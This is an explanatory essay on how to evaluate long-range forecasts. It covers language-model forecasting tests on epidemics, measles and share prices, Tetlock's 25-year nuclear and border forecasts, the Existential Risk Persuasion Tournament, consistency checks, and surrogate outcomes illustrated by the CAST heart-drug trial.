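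To test this explanation without the complications of a strategy game, they simulated 50 epidemics. The simulation divides a population of *N* people into *S* who can still catch the disease, *I* who are infected, and the rest, who have recovered. Each day's new infections are *β* × *S* × *I* / *N*, where *β* is the transmission rate. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow exponentially. At some point between day 70 and day 149, a public-health measure cuts transmission by 30% to 70%. The models saw only the first 60 days, as unlabelled numbers, and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

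More capable models did worse on these epidemics (correlation −0.62). As a control, the researchers used series that grew in a straight line and then dropped. More capable models did better on these (+0.61), and also when the drop was permanent (+0.70). An appendix describes the control's correlation as null instead of positive, but neither version shows a reversal, so a drop alone is not enough to put the weaker models ahead. The researchers did not test accelerating growth that never breaks, so the evidence that a break is necessary is less direct.

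They also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 in two sizes, each before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On simulated epidemics at 210 days, the larger raw model's typical error was about 22 times the smaller one's. Assistant training made the error more than ten times worse on 41% of the series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. At 16 days, it didn't make the error that much worse on any series. These models just continued the sequence of numbers, so the problem doesn't come from asking for five percentiles.

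### Measles, influenza and hyperinflation

Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in COVID-19 cases, American house prices before the 2008 crash and consumer prices during hyperinflation, with correlations between −0.54 and −0.67. However, they chose these cases because they knew the growth trend had broken. The measles test is more convincing because they included every season from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine, in each state where the records for that season were good enough, for a total of 1,339 series. The models received 12 weeks of case counts, beginning in late summer, and forecast the following weeks.

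The correlation between model capability and forecasting performance was +0.64 at two weeks, reached zero by about eight weeks, and was −0.41 at twenty weeks, with an interval from −0.69 to −0.03. This result is also somewhat fragile, since leaving out three models from Mistral halved the sixteen-week correlation to −0.20.

Influenza showed no reversal. The correlation was +0.14 on recent American data and +0.22 on historical epidemics. Neither was statistically significant, and the historical test included only seven models. The researchers think influenza doesn't grow steeply enough to cause a reversal, and they had named steep growth as the trigger before they tested either disease.

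*EpiCastBench* (2026) tested specialised models on epidemic data and found the opposite change. Conventional models kept up with large pre-trained ones such as TimesFM and Chronos-2 at short horizons but fell behind at longer ones, so the best short-horizon models don't always lose their lead.

One objection to the measles test is that it didn't tell the models what the numbers were, whereas anyone asking for a forecast would. Adding one sentence to the prompt saying that the series showed the course of a communicable disease changed the correlation at twenty weeks from −0.50 to −0.08 among the 23 models with enough usable answers. For COVID-19, naming the country and the start date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Much of the reversal on diseases may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

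For hyperinflation, however, naming the country and the period made no difference. Yet when asked directly what was happening to the economy in each of 12 episodes, four models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. In one forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but it still followed the trend and gave middle estimates about seven million times too high. A model may describe a risk correctly but fail to allow for it in its estimates, so a tester who only asks about the risk would miss the problem.

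### How much depends on the scoring rule

More capable models still did better on yes-or-no questions when the researchers calculated those scores from the same numerical forecasts they scored with the CRPS. On the four quantities that often fall, more capable models were better at predicting whether the outcome would exceed the typical value (+0.50) but did worse on the CRPS (−0.51). On measles, they did better at each of nine thresholds that covered most of the range of actual case counts, so most of their losses on the CRPS must have come from the probability they gave to case counts higher than almost any that occurred.

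These huge overshoots were exceptions, and the models' upper estimates were usually too low. At sixteen weeks, the actual number of measles cases fell below a model's 90th percentile only 21% of the time on average, when it should have done so 90% of the time. More capable models came closer to getting their upper estimates right, but they had worse average scores because some of their overshoots were enormous. Three of the worst models had average errors above 100,000 cases, while the Mistral models' averages were around 400.

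Whether this makes the more capable models worse depends on what the forecast is for. A health service that would build hospitals based on a forecast should worry about rare, very large errors. If it wants to know whether cases will exceed its current capacity, it should prefer the models that do better on yes-or-no questions.

When something grows exponentially, the CRPS also penalizes overestimating the growth rate more than underestimating it by the same amount. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, compare a forecaster who underestimates the growth rate by *ε* with one who overestimates it by *ε*. After time *t*, the first forecaster's error in the number of cases is e^(−*εt*) times the second's. If both are off by 0.1 a week, the first forecaster's error is 82% as large as the second's after two weeks, but only 14% as large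 after twenty. A model that underestimates growth therefore scores increasingly better than one that overestimates it as the horizon lengthens, even if both misjudge the growth rate equally.

They recommend also scoring the logarithms of the case counts, which measures relative error. When they did this for European COVID-19 forecasts, the ranking of the models changed, and the two rankings agreed less at longer horizons. Merrill and colleagues don't report a log score for measles, so it is unclear how much of the reversal would remain under one.

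Even so, their results expose a gap in tests that use only yes-or-no questions, as ForecastBench did through the summer of 2026. Such a test can't distinguish a model that expects a few hundred extra cases from one that expects a few million. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to add questions about ranges of values, which could show whether models make this error on current events.

### A change of leader on share prices

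In one study of share prices, the best model depended on the horizon. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to look up prices and news about American companies and predict their shares' returns. They compared it with larger general-purpose models, including GLM-5.3, on 396 tasks with decision dates between May 2025 and June 2026. A forecast scored zero if it got the direction wrong, and otherwise scored higher the closer it came to the actual size of the move. For example, predicting a 3% rise when the share rose 5% earned 75 points out of 100.

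| | 1 to 10 trading days | 21 to 126 trading days | All tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained model | 56.4 | 52.3 | 54.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.9 | 57.4 | 52.4 |

A tester who stopped after two weeks would have picked the trained model for six-month forecasts too, even though GLM-5.3 scored higher on the longer tasks. The trained model had the higher overall score because 59% of the tasks were short. GLM-5.3 would have had the higher overall score if fewer than about 40% had been short.

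However, GLM-5.3's lead on the longer tasks may not reflect forecasting skill. It was released on 14 August 2026, when the outcomes of the first test period, and probably most of the second, were already known, so its training data may have contained some of them. On the last period it scored only 28.1, while a simple rule that extends recent trends scored about 42 in every period, so the tasks don't seem to have become much harder. A model is also more likely to have learned that a share price rose sharply over six months than that it rose on a particular day, which would help it most on the longer tasks.

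The tasks were also unusual because Guo and colleagues used the outcomes to select them, keeping only those where the evidence available at the time had pointed towards what happened. In the last period, 130 of 412 candidate tasks qualified. On all 412, GLM-5.3 came last of the six systems compared, with a score of 19.3, and the trained model came first, with 35.2. The study doesn't divide those results by horizon, so it doesn't show which model is better at long forecasts on ordinary tasks.

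The general-purpose models overestimated change in epidemics but underestimated it in share prices, where they typically predicted moves less than half as large as the real ones. More capable models therefore don't exaggerate change in every field, and a tester can't correct for the horizon by scaling down predictions by the same proportion in all of them.

### What a simulation can and can't replace

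Unlike the real world, a simulation can show what would have happened if one thing had been different. Researchers can copy a saved game, make one change and play both versions to the end. *ForecastBench-Sim* includes two such trials, one switching a civilisation's government to a republic and the other giving it 500 gold. When the prompt mentioned the change, the forecasts of all nine models moved closer, on average, to what happened in the altered game. But in a separate trial, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score worsened from 0.169 to 0.360 when the prompt mentioned the change of government. These small demonstrations show that such questions can have answers, but they reveal little about how well models answer them.

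The researchers also suggest replaying the same position many times with different random events, which would allow a check that real history can't provide because it happens only once. If a civilisation collapsed in 30 of 100 replays, a forecast of 30% would be close to correct.

Good forecasts of a game are evidence about real forecasts only if the skill transfers, and some of it seems to. Models that did well on yes-or-no questions in the game also tended to do well on ForecastBench's questions about real data series, with an overall correlation of +0.43. However, the ForecastBench scores cover horizons of a year or less, and a turn has no fixed length in real time, so we can't tell from them whether skill at forecasting turn 270 carries over to forecasting 2040. Ten people also tried 24 of the numerical questions, but their average forecast did no better than spreading the probability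 evenly over the possible answers, so there is no useful human comparison yet.

Freeciv also leaves out much of what makes the distant future hard to predict. Its rules never change, and its computer-controlled players follow fixed instructions. Real governments and companies can respond to a forecast or invent something nobody had listed as a possibility. A model that learns how Freeciv's civilisations usually rise and fall may have learned little about institutions that change their own rules.

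*FutureSim* (2026) shortens the wait differently, by replaying real news from after a model's training data end. The model updates its forecasts as each batch of news arrives. It can't do anything that would change events, because the test would then need to simulate accurately what would have happened instead. Like any fair backtest, the replay covers only a few months for a newly trained model.

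## Human forecasts over 25 years and the existential risk tournament

Language models are too new for anyone to have scored their forecasts for ten years ahead, but some human forecasts are old enough to score. In 1988 and 1997, political forecasters estimated which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change within 25 years, and the last of those deadlines passed in 2022. A much larger tournament in 2022 collected forecasts about threats to humanity up to 2100. The older forecasts give some evidence of long-range skill, but it rests on a handful of events. In the tournament, people who were accurate over about three years held no distinctive view of the risks by 2100, and nobody will know until at least 2030 whether their accuracy lasts.

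### The forecasts of 1988 and 1997

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected the older forecasts as a sideline to a large study of expert political judgement. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, with at least one verified test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a region would secede or a border would move. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* after the last 25-year deadline had passed.

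They wanted to know whether specialists did better than highly educated generalists. They identified specialists from what the forecasters said about their own careers and publications. They counted four specialists in nuclear proliferation in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and nine in borders and secession in 1997.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Tetlock had asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years but about India only in 1988, so after 25 years the answer to five of the 42 nuclear questions was "yes". The answer to nine of the 40 border questions was also "yes". The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better). The "true base rate" rows show the score for using the actual frequency of change as the probability for every candidate, which nobody could have known in advance.

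| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always "no" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Nuclear weapons: true base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always "no" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
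| Borders: true base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists did no better at five years than a forecast that no country would go nuclear, but at 25 years their error was less than half of that forecast's. On borders, specialists were no more accurate than non-specialists at any horizon. Both groups beat the base rate by about a third at five years, but by only about an eighth at 25.

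Brier scores are hard to compare across horizons, because they tend to rise as more of the events have time to happen. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to three commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC), which measures only how well forecasts separate events from non-events. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about something that happened is higher than a randomly chosen forecast about something that didn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if a forecaster gives 60% to a country that later tests a bomb, and 10%, 20%, 50% and 80% to four countries that never do, the AUC is 0.75, because the 60% is higher than three of the other four forecasts.

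The curve in the name plots real cases caught against false alarms at every threshold for acting on a forecast. A government that acted whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of proliferation cases, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases.

On nuclear weapons, the specialists' AUC barely fell, from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75. But a high AUC doesn't mean the probabilities were right. A forecaster who gave 2% to every country that went nuclear and 1% to every other country would get a perfect AUC of 1.

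### How much evidence this is

These figures rest on very few events. Pakistan, in the 1997 round, was the only country to go nuclear within five years of a forecast. Catching 82% of cases therefore means that nine of the 11 specialists gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance of doing so.

At 25 years, the five "yes" answers come from three countries, and four of the five had come true by year ten. The only event more than ten years after a forecast was North Korea's test, 18 years after the 1988 round, and only four specialists and nine generalists had made that forecast. Between years ten and 25, forecasters succeeded mostly by correctly expecting countries not to go nuclear. The researchers report a p-value below 0.001 for the specialists' lead over the generalists, but their test treats 126 averages as separate evidence even though the same country can supply six of them.

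Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge most of the weaknesses. Besides the small samples and the crude measure of expertise, they mention that forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The scale also had no options between 0% and 10%, although most of the events were unlikely, and 65% of all forecasts were zero.

The researchers also chose subjects that would give forecasters a fair chance. They wanted variables that have known warning signs and change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years. They avoided questions that were too hard, such as who would be the American president in 25 years, and questions that were too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb.

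### Sceptics and meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues describe two views of such results. Radical sceptics believe that small accidents change the course of history, so nobody can forecast world politics more than a few years ahead and any apparent success is luck. Meliorists expect that some subjects, but not others, can be predicted decades ahead.

A sceptic can point out that specialists had no advantage on questions about borders, and that the researchers concede "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The study covered only two subjects and one period, so a single success could be due to chance.

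Meliorists reply that the nuclear specialists were not simply more alarmed than everyone else. On average, the specialists gave Pakistan a 71% chance of going nuclear within 25 years, compared with the generalists' 51%, but they gave Saudi Arabia only 6%, compared with the generalists' 14%. Their lead also held when the researchers counted only the three countries that went nuclear, so it didn't come from easy cases such as Sweden.

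Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggests that expertise helps when the causes of an event are regular but not obvious. A country needs particular technology and a strong motive to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists know to look for both. Borders change for many local reasons, and few people are experts on both Quebec and Eritrea. His explanation fits the results, but he proposed it after seeing them.

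Luck is harder to rule out, because history happens only once. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. None was, so the specialists got the better score. If one had been used by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 on the 10-year and 25-year questions, against 0.73 for the others. The researchers note that nobody will ever know whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller.

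The results are enough to reject the claim that nobody can forecast anything in world politics 25 years ahead. They are of little use for testing forecasts on other subjects, because a tester would first need to know whether a new subject is more like nuclear proliferation or borders.

### Why so few old forecasts can be scored

Luke Muehlhauser looked for similar records on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know how far to trust the long-range forecasts behind its grants. He concluded in his 2019 review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, that it is hard to learn much from past forecasting exercises.

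Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected reliable weather forecasts to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

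Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. In most cases Muehlhauser found no simple rule or comparison group against which to judge how hard the forecasts had been. Few organisers seem to have planned to check the answers, so forecasters had little reason to try hard. Very few studies could show why some forecasters did better than others. The results of even a well-run study might not apply to a foundation's own forecasts, which its staff write quickly and often vaguely.

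Writing resolution criteria after the event causes further errors. Muehlhauser commissioned a study of more than 400 old forecasts, and the study treated each one as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 who would have jobs in 1990 at 55.2%, fairly close to the true figure of 58.5%. The study marked it as wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

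Tetlock's forecasts avoid many of these problems, since they have fixed deadlines, numerical probabilities and a comparison group. Muehlhauser also examined the often-repeated finding from Tetlock's larger project that expert accuracy declined towards chance within five years. His figures imply that experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes over one or two years, and about 13% over longer periods, usually three to five years. Accuracy was low at both horizons, but it fell only slightly between them.

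### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. The organisers hoped to learn whether people who forecast well in the short run hold particular views about the distant future. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

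According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on those 38. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Both superforecasters and experts did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

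Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

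The experts therefore did better on AI, even though the overall scores were close. Hadshar, who wrote up these forecasts with the institute, reports that AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters. There is some reason to prefer the experts' view if only the AI questions are scored, but not if all 38 are. Deciding which short-run questions are relevant takes judgement, and four questions are too few to settle which group is right.

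### What the missing correlation means

The institute also compared individual participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so short-run accuracy so far gives no reason to prefer either the high estimates or the low ones.

The institute compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about long-run questions, so its results don't show whether short-run skill transfers to those questions. Testing that would require comparing short-run accuracy with long-run accuracy, which nobody can measure yet.

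Suppose the right estimate for some risk by 2100 is 1%, and every accurate short-run forecaster says 1%. Half of the inaccurate ones say 0.1%, and the other half say 10%. The rank correlation between short-run accuracy and estimated risk would then be zero, even though short-run skill had carried over perfectly to the long-run question.

A strong correlation wouldn't prove that skill on short-run questions carries over to long-run ones either. Predicting no change worked well on the short-run questions, partly because many of them concerned unlikely events or slow trends. People who habitually expect little change would therefore tend to look accurate in 2025 and give low estimates for 2100. This would produce the correlation even if expecting little change turns out to be wrong for the rest of the century.

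Measurement error may also hide a real relationship. With only 38 questions, luck affects each person's accuracy score, which pulls any correlation towards zero. All the participants were selected for skill or knowledge, so they may differ less from one another than forecasters in general do.

The next group of questions resolves in 2030, and the institute plans to compare people's accuracy over the first few years with their accuracy over five to eight years. This will directly test whether skill at short-term forecasting carries over to longer periods, though only up to eight years. Waiting can never provide a fair test of forecasts about human extinction, because nobody would be left to record a "yes". If people survive to score the forecasts, whoever gave the lowest probability will always have the best score.

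### Paying forecasters to predict one another

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. This method rewards forecasters for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers.

Karger and colleagues explain the incentive with an example in which three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. Each can write zero with no work, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or arrive at 500 million after serious modelling. They can't confer, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all write zero and win. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious modelling, the other two can win only by doing it too.

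This argument holds only if serious work leads everyone to the same number, and that number could still be wrong. On questions that did resolve, reciprocal scoring had good results only for people's middle estimates. When the researchers compared full ranges, people under reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than people scored on outcomes (p = 0.03).

Karger and colleagues also tried the method on policy. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many American deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies or packages of policies would prevent. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings had a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths without any of the policies. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. Forecasters can therefore agree about policy and still be far off on a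 closely related question, though this error doesn't show that their policy rankings were wrong.

Reciprocal scoring can discourage people from using what they know. A forecaster who has read an important article that the other group has probably missed will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) that all of them miss it. Large teams don't help when an AI system notices things no human on the panel would. A better answer from that system might be further from the panel's median and so get a worse score.

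In the tournament, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. If reciprocal scores predicted long-run accuracy, this would favour the lower estimates. However, Hadshar points out that superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Their higher scores may just reflect familiarity with each other's views.

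### Checking whether forecasts fit together

In a consistency check, the tester asks several related questions and looks for answers that can't all be right. This doesn't require a second group or an outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that puts the chance of a Democratic win in a presidential election at 60% and the chance of a Republican win also at 60%. Someone who sold the model a ticket on each party for 60 cents, with the winning ticket paying a dollar, would collect $1.20 and pay out at most a dollar, making at least 20 cents whoever won. The paper uses a version of this guaranteed profit to measure how inconsistent a forecaster is.

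They then checked whether consistent models were also accurate, using questions that resolved in the summer of 2024. The most informative check tested whether the chance of one event, multiplied by the chance of a second event if the first happens, equals the chance of both. Models that broke this rule more severely also had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. Checking that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% was a much less reliable guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Some of the relationship exists because better models tend to do better at everything.

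A model with no forecasting skill can still pass some consistency checks. If it answers 50% to every question, its probabilities for an event and its opposite always add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues also built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks the system targeted, but they didn't reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Consistency may therefore be a useful sign of skill in models that nobody has trained to be consistent, but a poor target for training.

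The researchers wrote 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, hoping that the method would also work for distant events. Their evidence that the method tracks accuracy comes only from questions that resolved within a few months.

For long horizons, a tester can also compare the same forecaster's answers for different periods. If a risk stays constant, a 20% chance over five years implies 1 − 0.8² = 36% over ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% over 25. Most of Tetlock's forecasters raised their estimates by less than the formula implies when they started from 10% or more. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate, although the difference in consistency could be chance. A departure from the formula isn't always a mistake, because risks can rise or fall over time.

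Forecasters can pass a consistency check and still disagree widely. Someone who sees a constant 1% chance of nuclear war each year should put the chance over a century at 63%, while someone who sees a constant 0.01% chance each year should put it at 1%.

### The path not taken

Decision-makers need to know how their choices would change the future. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, a government might be interested to hear that Iran has a 30% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, but it would much rather know how that chance would change if the United States eased or tightened its sanctions.

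Waiting can't settle this, even for short-run questions with perfectly clear criteria. Karger and colleagues suggest asking how doubling American funding for the World Health Organization would affect the chance of a pandemic that kills more than a million people in 2023. Suppose two forecasters give these answers:

| | With doubled funding | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecaster A | 8% | 10% |
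| Forecaster B | 8% | 4% |

A thinks the money would reduce the risk from 10% to 8%, and B thinks it would raise the risk from 4% to 8%. If the United States doubles the funding, the tester can score only the 8% forecasts, so A and B get the same score whatever happens. If it doesn't, the tester can score only the 10% and 4% forecasts. B will score better if there is no such pandemic, but the tester still won't know what the money would have done.

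The same problem makes the forecasts from 1988 and 1997 harder to interpret. The nuclear specialists gave Iran an average chance of 52% of declaring itself a nuclear power within 25 years, and it didn't. They may have overestimated the danger, or they may have been right about where Iran was heading, and sanctions or the threat of force stopped it. The Brier score is the same in both cases. When the researchers recalculated the scores as if Iran had gone nuclear, the specialists' lead over the generalists grew slightly, but the recalculation can't show which policy kept Iran from doing so.

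Researchers can compare alternatives by assigning them at random, as in a randomised trial of business advice, or by replaying a simulated game. A government choosing a treaty or a sanctions policy usually faces a single case, and the longer the horizon, the more later decisions affect the result. In 1919, the economist John Maynard Keynes warned that the Treaty of Versailles would have dangerous consequences in Germany, and many people credit him with anticipating the Second World War. But the war also depended on the rise of the Nazi Party and on other countries' policy of appeasement, which Keynes could not have foreseen. Even with a detailed record of what followed the treaty, historians can't observe what would have followed a milder one.

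## The CAST heart drug trial: when an early measure misleads

Unlike historians, doctors can assign people to alternatives at random and compare what happens. But deaths may take years to accumulate, so medical researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. These surrogate outcomes can mislead badly. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) of the late 1980s, two drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats as intended, but more than twice as many patients died on them as on a placebo. Statisticians have worked out the conditions under which an early measure can replace a late one. Their methods have done well on a job-training programme and on many changes to websites, but checking the conditions requires past cases in which someone waited for the late outcome.

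### The trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and leave the survivor with extra heartbeats, which come before the heart has time to fill. Survivors with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* describes a plausible mechanism, in which extra beats turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that stops the heart from pumping. Doctors therefore had good reason to expect drugs that suppressed the beats to save lives, but nobody had shown that they did.

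CAST set out to test this. According to Veeva's registry record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 hospitals and clinics began enrolling patients in June 1987, planning to include 4,400. The patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour and felt few or no symptoms from them. In the first phase, they tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) while doctors recorded their heartbeats. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase. A drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 (75%), and only these patients went on to the second phase, in which the investigators randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. The patients in the drug group had therefore already shown the early improvement.

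The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death from irregular heartbeat, or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two death rates runs from 1.6 to 4.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. Journal Watch (1991) reports that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died. Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo. The investigators could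 not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

The researchers continued testing moricizine in a follow-up trial, CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that they changed the entry rules to find patients at greater risk of serious irregular heartbeats, who might have benefited more. They stopped that trial in August 1991, also because of excess deaths.

In *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moye call the results for encainide and flecainide especially surprising because the patients had only a moderate risk of dying from irregular heartbeats. Some heart attack survivors die regardless of treatment, so without a placebo group, doctors could easily have blamed the disease for deaths that the drugs caused.

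### Prentice's condition

In April 1989, the month in which CAST stopped the two drugs, a journal published a definition of a surrogate that would have ruled out this use of extra heartbeats. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, requires that once we know the early measure, knowing which treatment a patient received tells us nothing more about the late outcome. Writing *W* for the treatment, *S* for the early measure and *Y* for the late outcome, the condition is

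P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

Prentice stated this condition in terms of death rates over time. At every moment, patients with the same history on the early measure must face the same risk of death, whichever treatment they had. The early measure must also help predict the late outcome, since otherwise a change in it would not be evidence about that outcome.

Suppose that 2% of patients with few extra beats die within a year, compared with 6% of those with many, and that half the patients on placebo have few. A drug raises that share to 90%. The table compares a drug that affects survival only by suppressing extra beats with one that also has a side effect that adds five percentage points to everyone's risk:

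| | Deaths among patients with few extra beats | Deaths among patients with many | All deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placebo | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Drug without the side effect | 2% | 6% | 2.4% |
| Drug with the side effect | 7% | 11% | 7.4% |

Only the drug without the side effect meets Prentice's condition. On the other drug, a patient with few extra beats has a 7% risk of death, compared with 2% on placebo. A researcher who looked only at extra beats could not distinguish the two drugs. Comparing patients within each group wouldn't help either, because extra beats predict death equally well in every row.

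Whether a measure qualifies depends on the treatments being compared. In Prentice's example, how much people smoke may be a good early measure for comparing educational programmes that aim to prevent lung cancer, because they work by getting people to smoke less. It would be useless for testing a pill meant to prevent lung cancer in people who keep smoking.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" that many measures would qualify. He cited a large trial in which one group smoked less and ended up with lower blood pressure and cholesterol, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear.

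### Why correlation is not enough

A treatment can correlate with a better early measure, and that measure with a better late outcome, even when the treatment correlates with a worse late outcome. If the first two correlations are both 0.6, for example, the correlation between treatment and late outcome can be anything from −0.28 to 1.

*When is correlation transitive* proves this by treating each variable as an arrow and the correlation between two variables as the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53°. If the treatment is 53° from the early measure, and the early measure is 53° from the late outcome, then the treatment and the late outcome can point in the same direction (a correlation of 1) or be as much as 106° apart (a correlation of −0.28). In general, if the two known correlations are *r* and *s*, the third lies within

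*rs* ± √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *s*²))

which here gives 0.36 ± 0.64.

The negative end of the range is easy to construct. Measure all three variables in standard deviations, and suppose that

late outcome = 1.2 × early measure − treatment

One extra unit of treatment raises the early measure by 0.6, which improves the late outcome by 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72. But the treatment also directly lowers the late outcome by 1, so the net effect is −0.28. The early measure still has a correlation of 0.6 with the late outcome.

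*Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive* shows that if one correlation is 0.6, the other must exceed 0.8 to guarantee that the third is positive. Few early measures predict late outcomes that well. Prentice's condition helps because it removes the direct effect. If the condition holds and the variables are linearly related, two correlations of 0.6 give a third of exactly 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Even an early measure that causes better late outcomes can mislead. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the "surrogate paradox" as a case in which a treatment improves the early measure on average, and improving the early measure improves the late outcome on average, but the treatment makes the late outcome worse. A harmful side effect or a hidden common cause can produce this result. For example, people with a lot of free time may use a website heavily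 both this week and next year. An analyst who attributes all of that pattern to this week's use will overestimate the long-term benefit of a change that increases this week's use.

Medical statisticians therefore check both whether patients who do better on an early measure also live longer and whether treatments that improve the measure more also extend life more. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that early measures for cancer usually pass the first check but pass the second less often. Only the second check shows whether an early measure can be used to choose between treatments, and it needs data from many trials that recorded both the early measure and survival.

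### Combining several early measures

One early measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. For example, smaller school classes might raise later earnings by improving children's mathematics, reading and social skills, and a mathematics test would miss the gains in reading and social skills. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early outcomes into a single prediction of the later outcome.

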